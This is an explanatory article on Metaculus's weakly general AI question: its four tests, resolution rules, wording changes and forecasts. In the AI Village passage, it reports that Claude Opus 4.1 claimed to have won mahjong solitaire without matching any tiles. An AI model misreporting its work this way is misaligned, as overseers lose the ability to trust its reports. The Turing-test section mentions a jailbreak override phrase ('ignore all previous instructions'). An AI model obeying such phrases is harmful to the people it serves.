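# Metaculus's weakly general AI question and the 2025 debate over its resolution criteria

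## What the question asks and how it is decided

The weak AGI question is a forecasting question on the website Metaculus: "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" It opened on 18 January 2020 and was still open in late October 2026. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means software that can match people across most intellectual tasks instead of excelling at one. The question replaces that loose idea with four tests: a conversation in which the machine must pass for a human, a set of ambiguous sentences, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. A single system has to pass all four, and the answer is the date when someone first described that system publicly.

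The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created Metaculus, which collects and combines its users' forecasts. Users state probabilities instead of trading as they would in a prediction market, and the site scores their forecasts once the answer is known. Scoring requires resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine when and how a question is resolved. Metaculus likens these criteria to a legal contract, because two forecasters who think the same text describes different events cannot both be scored fairly.

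The page for the weak AGI question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), gives only the author's first name, but he is almost certainly Aguirre. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the question's text as of March 2023, including his reason for asking it. Researchers disagreed widely about when general AI might arrive. In one survey, half of them gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later. The author hoped that Metaculus users could narrow this range.

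### Reading a forecast of a date

Forecasters answer a date question by drawing a curve over a range of dates, higher where they think the event is more likely. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability they give to the answer falling between them. The range for this question ends in 2200, but forecasters can also put probability beyond that.

Metaculus merges the curves into a community prediction. It keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight of e^√n, so recent forecasts count for much more than old ones. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that on a question with *N* forecasters, about √N of them must enter or revise a forecast to shift the result substantially. The weak AGI question had 1,663 forecasters in July 2025, so about 41 of them could substantially shift a prediction that newspapers attributed to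 a crowd of well over a thousand.

Metaculus also has a rule against stale forecasts, but it has little effect on this question. As of November 2026, a forecast expired by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renewed it. This question's lifetime is 180 years, so a forecast on it would last 18 years by default.

In July 2025 Metaculus showed a median of 2 May 2027, with quartiles at 28 December 2025 and 9 May 2030. This means the community thought the answer was as likely as not to fall before May 2027. Forecasters gave a one in four chance to a date before the end of 2025, one in four to a date after early May 2030, and an even chance to the period between. That period spans more than four years, with about 16 months before the median and 36 after it. The community also put 1.5% on a date after 2200, which is as close as the format comes to "never".

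### The four tests

The question's preamble calls all four tasks easy for "a typical college-educated human". The bar is ordinary competence, shown in four unrelated places.

For the Turing test, the system must be able to "reliably pass" a conversation "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". The Loebner Prize was a chatbot contest, now discontinued. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the format from archived rules that run up to 2018. Four judges, four bots and four humans took part in four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one bot and one human for 25 minutes by instant message. A bot that fooled half the judges would win silver. This is an adversarial Turing test because the judges are trying to catch the machine, though the criterion doesn't use the word "adversarial". The post rates it the hardest of the four conditions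 for that reason.

The system must score at least 90% on a "robust version" of the Winograd Schema Challenge. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve using common knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" could grammatically refer to either object, but readers know it means the trophy. Winogrande, a much larger collection of such problems, is given as an example, and a comparable set also qualifies if people score 90% or more on it.

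The mathematics test uses the SAT, the American college admissions exam. The system must take the full mathematics section of a standard paper from about 2015 to 2020 and reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students, which was a score of 600 in 2016. It must work from images of the exam pages alone, so it has to read the diagrams and typesetting. The March 2023 text adds that the training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, though it allows other collections of mathematics problems if they are arguably distinct from the SAT.

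The last task is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game in which the player explores a maze of rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors. The system must learn the game from visual input and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, using the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. Game-playing programs of the time commonly practised for far longer than any person could. Under the cap, a system that needed years of simulated play would fail even if it ended up playing perfectly.

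A single "unified" system must pass all four tests. In the question's examples, such a system can explain how it reached an answer on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema, or can report its progress in the game and name the objects on the screen. According to a parenthetical note, the requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised parts "cobbled together" for the occasion, not to add a fifth test, of introspection. The criteria don't specify how much supporting software a general model may use before it counts as a bundle, which leaves a good deal to judgement.

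### Who decides, and on what evidence

Our World in Data's copy of the question gives two ordinary ways to settle it. Somebody can demonstrate a system that meets the criteria, or developers can make a "confident credible statement" that their existing system is able to meet them. The second way is lenient, since a company need not run any of the tests in public. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, a panel made up of the question's author and two AI experts, whom the author chooses in good faith, decides by majority vote.

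*Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was based on the Metaculus question and ran on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. Its outcome, however, depended on agreement among "industry experts". One user declined to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. A small named panel at least makes it clear whose judgement counts.

The Metaculus question does not appoint anyone to run the Turing test or to connect a new model to an Atari game, and developers have little commercial reason to issue a statement about either. A system could therefore have all the required abilities for months while the question stayed open.

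The rule for fixing the date partly makes up for this. The answer is the first day on which the system "and its capabilities" appeared in a talk, press release, paper or other public report, even if the panel decides later that the system qualifies. If a company announced a model in June 2025 and the panel accepted it in 2027, the answer could still be June 2025. The phrase about capabilities leaves room for argument, because a launch announcement might not mention Montezuma's Revenge, and the panel would then have to choose between the date of the launch and that of the later demonstration. Either way, a qualifying system could already exist while the question is still open. Forecasters seem to have allowed for that. On 26 October 2026 Metaculus listed a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, which means that the community gave a one-in-four chance to dates more than a month in the past. Some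 of that weight may have come from people who had not updated their forecasts.

Under Metaculus's general rules, only administrators can enter a resolution, and they follow the written criteria wherever a reasonable reading allows. For its most important questions, the site also uses Resolution Councils, which are named people with authority to settle a question. The three-person panel works in much the same way. Instead of giving a date, administrators can mark a question "Ambiguous" if the facts are too unclear or, since April 2023, "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question's wording or assumptions turned out to be flawed. Nobody receives a score in either case.

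An older question about the Loebner Prize has run into this trouble. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) asked about the medal itself, and administrators resolved it as Ambiguous on 14 March 2025. The weak AGI question is safer because it requires only a test of the same type, but someone still has to decide what would have won a contest that no longer exists. The first criterion links to a separate question on the same standard, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*. By December 2024, that question had closed with 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%, but it had not been resolved and so offered no guidance.

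### How the wording changed

Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question after it opens because they can alter what people have already forecast. Administrators may still make them, and the weak AGI question changed in at least two ways.

Early copies of the question set out to define "an artificial general intelligence". By March 2023 the same sentence defined an "AI system", although the four tests below it had not changed. The title seems to have changed too, since the page's web address still contained "first artificial general intelligence system" long after the heading had become "weakly general AI". Metaculus's reason is unclear, but most likely it needed to distinguish the question from a more demanding AGI question it had since launched, whose web address used the same phrase. The new title was also more modest and a fairer description of what the tests measure.

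The second change was substantive. It removed the limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which was in the text in March 2023 but not in copies made in 2026. The reason again has to be inferred, but the limit had become hard to apply. Developers train large language models on huge amounts of web text, where SAT papers and their solutions are plentiful, and outsiders cannot count how many a given model's training data includes. A strict reading of the limit could have disqualified almost every leading model, however good it was at mathematics.

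Dropping it made the third test easier to pass, so forecasts from early 2023 and from 2026 concerned slightly different events. The effect on the median was probably small, because forecasters who expected a long wait tended to have other obstacles in mind. For example, one Manifold trader who bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 cited Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system requirement, but not the SAT.

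### The stronger AGI question

Commentators often confuse the weak AGI question with Metaculus's harder one, which asks about the first "general AI system" with no "weakly" attached. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, for example, took its headline date from the weak AGI question, although the article described both. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces the harder question's text. Its tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans", so they can be much harder than those a typical graduate could do. The Turing test lasts two hours, is explicitly adversarial, and lets participants send images and audio as well as text, though a single well-designed demonstration is enough. The system must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must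 average 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled, and solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first attempt. An older version also required at least 75% in every subject of the exam set, but Metaculus had removed that condition by 15 March 2026. Both questions have the same single-system requirement. The panel has a larger role in the harder question, where its vote can settle the matter even when there is no dispute. On 26 October 2026 Metaculus gave a median of 3 September 2027 for the weak AGI question and 8 November 2030 for the harder one.

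## The Turing test, Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics

The conversation test is the most open to interpretation of the four, because the question defines it by reference to the Loebner Prize, a contest whose rules kept changing. The American inventor Hugh Loebner launched the prize in 1990. Each year the most humanlike program won a bronze medal, however poor it was. The silver award, worth $25,000, was for the first program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation, and no program ever won it.

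The contest used the format of four judges and 25-minute rounds in its last decade. In 2008 and 2009, judges had only five minutes to question a program and a person side by side, and in 2008 a program called Elbot fooled three of the twelve judges. The last contest, in 2019, had no human competitors, and members of the public chatted with programs they knew to be programs.

In the longer format, a finalist faced 100 minutes of questioning in total. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the judges as experts. The four judges in 2013 were all professors, but those in 2015 were two journalists, a film director and a writer.

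Metaculus administrators later took the Loebner silver standard to mean "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", and ruled out judges with little or no knowledge of the field. They reasoned that judges in past contests had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots, which suggested some knowledge of how such programs fail. They did not specify a length, a number of judges or a pass rate.

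### Jones and Bergen's experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes an experiment whose main results had appeared in a March 2025 preprint. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, then had to choose which was the person. Both tried to seem human. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, and the software delayed the machine's messages so they did not arrive implausibly fast.

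The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research subjects. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the person being judged. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

Two large language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, were each tested with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and gave it background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The experiment also included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the minimal prompt only, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA was a check on the interrogators, because if they could not pick it out, they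 were probably guessing, and a 50% score for any other system would not be evidence that it seemed human.

The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

| System and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
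| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A score of 50% means that interrogators could not tell the two apart. With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups, so interrogators chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that people compare what they read with their own idea of how humans and machines write, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than an actual human does. LLaMa's score with the persona was significantly above 50% on Prolific but not significantly different from 50% among the undergraduates. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

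### Whether the experiment met the criterion

As in a Loebner final, each judge in the experiment held simultaneous text conversations with a person and a machine, then had to choose which was the person. The Loebner silver prize required a program to fool half the judges, and GPT-4.5 fooled nearly three quarters in the experiment. The 2008 and 2009 finals also used a five-minute limit.

The result also beat the mark Alan Turing set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he asked whether an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Interrogators were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona and 64% of the time with the minimal prompt. Both versions therefore cleared Turing's mark, though the one with the minimal prompt would have fallen well short of silver. In a forum discussion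 of the preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one reader at first denied that AI had passed and conceded when shown Turing's own terms, but still thought Metaculus's stricter kind of test was a better sign of AGI.

The most obvious objection is that the games were too short. Eight messages give a judge little evidence, and interrogators who faced LLaMa did better in longer games. Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version with 205 Prolific participants and 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5, which passed for human in 59% of games, compared with 56% for LLaMa and 17% for ELIZA. These results answer much of the objection, although 15 minutes is still short of 25. Readers did not yet have the results in the spring of 2025.

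The judges are a bigger problem, because they were students and online workers and the administrators had asked for well-informed people. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", an instruction meant to override the model's prompt, such as one to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried either, and it is unclear whether the tactics improved accuracy or sharper interrogators happened to choose them.

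The evidence is mixed on whether knowledge of language models helps people spot the machine. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that people who knew more about language models, or who had played more games, were better at it. In the later experiments, neither knowledge of the models nor frequent use of chatbots had a consistent effect. However, those measures came from a survey of ordinary participants, and Jones and Bergen did not recruit specialists. The forum reader who doubted the result had tried the online version and identified the human with two questions: how many words the question contained, and then "are you sure?" One game proves little, and the opponent may have been one of the weaker systems, but a Loebner judge would have had 25 minutes to ask such questions.

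The March 2025 result fell short on the administrators' reading, mainly because of who the judges were. A panel that went by the criterion's wording alone could reasonably have accepted it. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (January 2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport described the wider dispute as unsettled, with some people holding that language models have passed the Turing test and others that they have not.

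### What "reliably" can mean

The criterion also requires the system to pass "reliably", but even a program that imitated people perfectly would fail almost a third of the time. Each of the four judges could only guess, so the program would have a one-half chance of fooling each one. Of the 16 equally likely sets of verdicts, it would fool nobody in one and exactly one judge in four. It would win silver in the other 11, where it fools at least two judges, so its chance of winning would be 11/16, or about 69%.

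Adding judges doesn't help, because the same program's expected score equals the pass mark. With 100 judges, it has only about a 54% chance of fooling at least 50. A small panel also makes it easier for bad programs to pass. If each judge had a 23% chance of picking ELIZA, as Jones and Bergen's interrogators did, ELIZA would win silver from four judges about 23% of the time. GPT-4.5, at 73%, would win about 94% of the time, and GPT-5, at 59%, about 81%. These figures assume that the judges decide independently and that informed judges are as easy to fool as laypeople, which is doubtful.

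If "reliably" means winning nearly every contest, a system has to seem more human than people do. That is an odd requirement for an imitation, though GPT-4.5 came close to meeting it with lay judges. A more sensible reading is that judges should do no better than chance over many games. Jones and Bergen used that standard and included ELIZA to check that their interrogators were paying attention. The question's panel would have to decide whether to accept a statistical result in place of a medal.

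### Refusals and excess knowledge

In 2024, critics of Metaculus's AGI forecasts also objected that a judge could expose any mainstream chatbot by asking it how to make chemical weapons, because it would respond with a stiff lecture that few people would give. Even a very capable model could keep failing for as long as its developer trained it to refuse. It would not be enough that the developer could easily build a version that passed, because the weak AGI question requires a system that exists.

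The usual reply is that a little extra training would remove the habit. One forecaster was willing to bet that less than $100,000 of extra training would bring existing models up to ordinary human performance on the test. Jones and Bergen's results partly support this. Changing the prompt alone raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%, and they argue that fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, could build the same behaviour into a model. Meta had also published LLaMa's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so outsiders could retrain it. But a judge who spends 25 minutes probing for refusals may still identify a system that can pass as a teenager for five minutes, and nobody had run that test.

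Knowing too much is a related weakness. Steve Worswick, who created the 2018 bronze medallist Mitsuku, observed that a program able to state the exact population of Norway does not seem very human. The 2025 interrogators made some of their most accurate choices when they picked a witness as the human because it did not know something. To meet the weak AGI question's criteria, a system therefore has to hide in conversation the sort of ability it must show in the mathematics exam. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* suggested in 2023 that fine-tuning, or perhaps prompting alone, could deal with this too, and the results with the persona prompt support that for short conversations.

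### Metaculus's other Turing test questions

Metaculus's two questions on the silver standard do not show how a panel would treat the March 2025 result. Forecasting on the "silver" test had closed months before the preprint, so the 60% forecast, with the middle half of forecasters between 40% and 75%, was not a verdict on GPT-4.5. The Loebner medal question resolved as Ambiguous about two weeks before the preprint.

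Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) sets its own, harder conditions instead of relying on the defunct Loebner contest, including conversations of at least two hours. In October 2025 its median was 10 May 2029, with quartiles in November 2026 and October 2033. That was two years later than the weak AGI question's median in July 2025, even though the weak AGI question also requires three other tests. Forecasters apparently thought the Loebner silver standard was much easier to meet than a two-hour test with informed judges. The comparison is rough because only 175 people had forecast on the longer test.

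*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) asked whether an AI would pass the version of the test set out in a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In October 2025, the community prediction was 85%. Manifold's *AGI When?* market also required a test of at least two hours. A trader commented there in April 2025 that the five-minute result did not qualify but was strong evidence that AI could already pass the full test or would do so very soon.

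### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012 as an improvement on the Turing test, with no judges for a program to charm or deceive. A proper schema comes in two versions. In the trophy and suitcase example, changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy. Nothing else in the sentence changes, so grammar doesn't help a program find the answer.

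The original challenge had only a few hundred sentences, and programs soon found shortcuts. WinoGrande, the example named in the resolution criteria, was meant to prevent this. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), its makers paid online workers to write about 44,000 problems, using random topics from the how-to site WikiHow for variety, and had other workers check that the answers were clear to people. They then trained groups of very simple classifiers on random portions of the data and threw out sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, since these probably contained telltale patterns of words, which left 12,282 problems. Each has a blank to fill with one of two candidates instead of a pronoun to interpret.

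People score 94% on WinoGrande, according to *WinoWhat* (2025), and the best model in the original 2019 study scored 79.1%. The weak AGI question's 90% threshold is four points below human performance.

GPT-3's published scores fall short of this test's threshold, although a tally by the business professor Ethan Mollick lists the OpenAI model as having passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI reported a best result of 89.7% on the original schemas, just under the threshold, and 77.7% on WinoGrande, far below it. OpenAI also found 132 of the 273 original schemas in GPT-3's training data, so the 89.7% may overstate the model's ability. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, which was still too low.

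A more specialised system had already passed the threshold. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that UNICORN, a model trained on commonsense problems, scored 91.2%, but argues that this did not reflect much progress in common sense. It points out that many WinoGrande items are not true Winograd schemas, and that slightly more than half of the filtered set have no twin. A program can therefore do well on them without the ability that Levesque wanted to measure.

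By 2025 the leading developers had mostly moved on to harder tests and rarely reported WinoGrande scores when they launched a model. The best models of that year could very likely exceed 90%, given their progress on harder reasoning problems, but a panel would have wanted an actual score. It would also have had to decide how strictly to interpret "robust". The answers to WinoGrande's official test are private, so researchers usually report results on a separate set of 1,267 problems whose answers are public and could have leaked into training data. *WinoWhat* reworded all of these problems and found that every model it tested did worse on the new versions. Memorised answers explained little of the drop, which suggests that it was due more to the models' sensitivity to phrasing than to their having seen the test.

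### SAT mathematics

The mathematics threshold was 600 points out of 800. According to OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 scored 590 on SAT mathematics and GPT-4 scored 700, around the 89th percentile of human students. A version of GPT-4 that could not see images scored 690, so seeing the diagrams made little difference.

OpenAI, however, did not follow the question's procedure. It gave GPT-4 the questions as text, with images where needed, whereas the criterion allows only images of the exam pages. In 2023 that difference could have lowered a model's score somewhat. It was unlikely to matter by 2025, when leading models routinely read photographed documents. That July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is much harder than the SAT, although they received the problems as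 text. A 2025 model would have fallen below 600 only if it had lost a great many marks by misreading diagrams.

The limit on training data, which Metaculus later removed, was a more serious obstacle than the mathematics. Critics were still citing it in 2024 and doubted that developers would disclose what they had trained on. To satisfy the limit, a developer would have had to search an enormous amount of web text for exam papers, including partial copies and questions reprinted in study guides, and then decide how many fragments made up one exam. OpenAI had checked for overlap between its test questions and GPT-4's training data, but that check shows whether the data included a particular question, not how many SAT papers it contained.

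The simplest defence against memorised answers is to use an exam written after the model's training ended. The weak AGI question ruled that out by specifying an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, and those exams had been online for years. The College Board, which runs the SAT, also replaced the paper exam with a digital one in 2023 and 2024, so new exams of the same kind stopped appearing. To meet the old wording, someone would have had to train a capable model on data with SAT exams deliberately removed, which no developer had a commercial reason to do.

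## Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system requirement

The game test requires ordinary skill after very little practice. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid where almost any careless step is fatal. To leave the first room, the explorer must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and then go back to open one of two doors, according to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). The player earns the first points by picking up the key.

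This is a bad starting point for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind most game-playing programs. Such a program begins with random moves and learns to repeat the ones that raise its score. In Montezuma's Revenge, random moves hardly ever reach the key, so the program has almost no scoring moves to repeat.

The 100-hour limit adds to the difficulty. An Atari console produces 60 frames a second, so 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. Learning programs usually pick an action once every four frames, which leaves them 5.4 million decisions. The joystick and button allow 18 inputs. If reaching the key took only ten particular inputs in a row, a program choosing at random would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Many routes work in practice, so the real odds are better but still poor. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned many other Atari games well but scored 0 on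 this one after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

### Specialised agents

Researchers made progress by rewarding programs for novelty as well as for points. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* gave DQN a bonus for reaching screens it had rarely seen. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) measured novelty with two neural networks. One converts each screen into a set of numbers by a fixed random rule, and the other learns to predict those numbers. The prediction error is larger for unfamiliar screens, so using it as a reward encourages the program to explore new places.

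| System | Frames | Equivalent play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 200 million | 926 hours | Score of 0 |
| DQN with novelty bonus (2016) | 50 million | 231 hours | 15 rooms |
| Random Network Distillation (2018) | 1.97 billion | 9,120 hours | 21 rooms in one run |
| Limit in the weak AGI question | 21.6 million | 100 hours | 24 rooms required |

Without the bonus, the 2016 program had seen two rooms at the same stage. The 21 rooms came from a run that rewarded the program only for novelty, not for its score. Random Network Distillation trained for 1.97 billion frames, equivalent to more than a year of continuous play and about 91 times the limit. The room counts also include every room a program entered at any point in training. The resolution criteria do not specify whether a system may visit its 24 rooms over many games or must visit them all in one.

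Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps a list of the places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. In its best-known form, it returned by restoring a saved state of the emulator (the software that imitates the console). A player with standard controls cannot do this. It found 37 rooms on average, counting those on later levels, but used more than a billion frames. Another shortcut was to start from a recording of human play, which spares the program most of the exploration the game is famous for. In OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, an agent began near the end of a recorded route to the key and practised from steadily earlier points: the ladder, then the jump over a skull, then the rope.

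DeepMind announced Agent57 about ten weeks after the weak AGI question opened. Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark, which was probably enough to settle a forecast from a 2016 survey of AI researchers, according to AI Impacts' *Atari early* (2020). But it trained for tens of billions of frames. In 2022 a successor from DeepMind passed the same baseline within 390 million frames, which is 18 times the question's limit. The question also requires exploring all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, and a player can beat the baseline on that game without doing so.

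On the Manifold market about weak AGI by the end of 2025, one trader said that AI had met every condition except the Turing test and the single-system requirement. Another replied that nobody had solved Montezuma's Revenge "to this degree". The second trader was right about the published specialist systems, which could play the game well but only after far more practice than the question allows.

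Progress on the game then slowed. In early 2021, 35 forecasters on Metaculus's *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) gave a median prediction of 1.08 million points for the best score by February 2023 from a model without built-in knowledge of the game. The best score was 43,791, which Go-Explore had already reached before the question opened. Researchers had most likely moved on to other problems.

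Forecasters nevertheless seem to have thought AI would learn the game before it overcame the other obstacles. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes of learning, compared with 100 hours for the weak AGI question. Its estimate in November 2025 was 29 April 2026, while the weak AGI question, by Anthony, had an estimate of 17 October 2027 at the end of October. Only 62 people had forecast on the 30-minute question, though, and some of their forecasts may have been years old.

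### General models and games in 2025

A large language model has the opposite strengths. It was probably trained on walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge and can explain what a key is for, but it is slow and often misreads the screen. It also needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Harnesses vary greatly in how much of the playing they do.

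The best-known results of 2025 were in Pokémon. NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* describes live streams in which Anthropic's Claude played Red and Google's Gemini played Blue. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue in May 2025. AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* reports that it was much slower than a person, made odd, repetitive mistakes and relied on a custom harness. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 later finished Red in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier o3.

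These were real feats of persistence, but Pokémon does not advance until the player acts, so a model can spend a minute on a move without penalty. Montezuma's Revenge runs in real time, and hazards such as the rolling skull keep moving while the model computes its next action.

Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, points out that Claude's Pokémon harness included tools made for that game, such as one for finding paths. The AI Village, a project that lets AI agents work together in public, tested agents without such tools. Shortly after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it gave seven agents a Linux computer each and told them to complete as many games as possible in a week. They worked three hours a day for five days and did not win any games. GPT-5 spent its playing time on Minesweeper but did not see the board accurately. Claude Opus 4.1 announced that it had won a game of mahjong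 solitaire, although it had not matched any tiles.

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at Tetris almost immediately because its harness let it act only every few seconds, and the blocks moved in the meantime. At one action every four seconds, a model would make 90,000 decisions in 100 hours, a sixtieth as many as a specialised Atari program gets. The agents also failed at Minesweeper, which has no moving pieces, so speed was not the only problem. Binksmith attributed the failures partly to weak vision and spatial reasoning, and noted that the week did not show the best these models could do with better tools.

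Several people tested AI on Montezuma's Revenge or a similar game in 2025. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, which the same author had drafted in January as koratkar (2025), describes the earliest attempt. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator played a simple platform game modelled on the first level. It worked out how to use a grappling hook from a vague description, but got stuck on the ladder because it could not see itself moving up. It finished after several hints, including an instruction to keep pressing "up". The author concluded that AI now satisfied the criterion's original intention, which is generous because the author had simplified the graphics and controls that made the real game difficult for Operator.

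In May, *PoE-World* (2025) tested a system that builds a model of the game's rules out of small programs and then uses it to plan. After a short demonstration that earned no points, the system collected the first key in both the original game and a rearranged version. No other method in the comparison collected it in either version. Collecting the key is only the beginning of the first room, but the system did it with very little experience, which the specialised agents had been unable to do.

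In *TextAtari*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave three small open language models written descriptions of 23 Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge. The models stayed below a tenth of human performance in more than 90% of the scenarios. The descriptions came from the console's memory, so even a perfect game would not have met the weak AGI question's rule about visual input.

The most direct test came in September, when *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) had GPT-4o play the real game. The model correctly said that it should fetch the key but failed to carry out the moves, and it scored 0, against 4,753 for a human player. GPT-4o was more than a year old by then, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2025. But it fits what happened in the AI Village, where newer models also had trouble seeing and acting.

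### What counts as one system

The single-system requirement is easy to apply to a program that sends exam questions to one model and game frames to another, but it is harder to apply to most real systems.

GPT-4.5 passed for human in Jones and Bergen's experiment only with a persona prompt that nobody would use for an exam. But the weights are the same whatever the prompt, and people also get different instructions for different tasks, so changing the prompt should not matter. GPT-5 is harder to place because in ChatGPT it consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. OpenAI called this a unified system and had not built it for these four tests. All its parts were general, so it seems to fit the purpose of the rule.

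A harness should count as part of the system, so its contents matter. Any harness has to pass screenshots to the model and press buttons. Software that stores the model's notes or shortens a long history is useful for many tasks and also looks acceptable. A pathfinder written for one game, however, supplies some of the skill under test. A harness that reads the explorer's position from the console's memory fails because the criterion allows only visual input.

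A language model could instead recognise the game and hand control to a trained specialist such as Agent57. The model could still describe the screen and report progress, as the question's examples require, but a separate program would be playing the game, which is close to what the question's author wanted to exclude. The case for accepting the system would be stronger if the model wrote the game-playing program itself, since writing programs is a general ability. That program would still have to work from the screen and stay within the limit on playing time.

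In any case, models were not good at writing game-playing programs. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) tested thirteen models on 16 simple games, which the programs had to play on their own. The average score was 0.155 and the best was 0.265, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined what the programs saw with how well they played. The main weakness was turning partial information about the screen into good sequences of moves.

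Ethan Mollick's tally has the opposite problem, because it combines passes by unrelated systems. According to Blockchain.News, on 14 February 2026 Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. *The Threshold of Weak AGI* (Smith, 2026) reports that he repeated the list on 10 March and remarked that "the labs could do the funniest thing right now". The joke was presumably that a company could achieve "weak AGI" by teaching a chatbot to play a game from 1984.

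The tally is a reasonable record of when each ability appeared, except for GPT-3, whose published Winograd scores were too low. It does not satisfy the resolution criteria, because it names three models and the question requires a single system. A newer model can very likely match older ones on school mathematics and Winograd schemas. This is less certain for the Turing test, where results depend on the prompt and a more capable model can be worse at hiding how much it knows. To settle the question, someone would have to run all the tests on the same system.

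### Whether one system has to be a broad one

A model trained specifically for the four tests would avoid the problem with Mollick's list, but it might not be general in any interesting sense. Colbourn and a commenter called fergusq argued over this on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. *AI Risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2026) had called for a worldwide pause in AI development, citing forecasts that gave a 10% chance of AGI that year. Fergusq replied that these forecasts rested on poor indicators, including the weak AGI question, because most of that question's tests were narrow and a system that passed them might not be good at anything else.

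Colbourn answered that this was the reason for requiring a single system, because one that could do four such different things without special training would be able to do many others. But fergusq pointed out that the text does not forbid special training. A developer could fine-tune GPT-5 on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge, and the same weights would handle all of them. Such a network would have no separate Atari component to object to. It could also describe its reasoning and progress, and those descriptions would not have to be accurate, since the question expressly does not test introspection.

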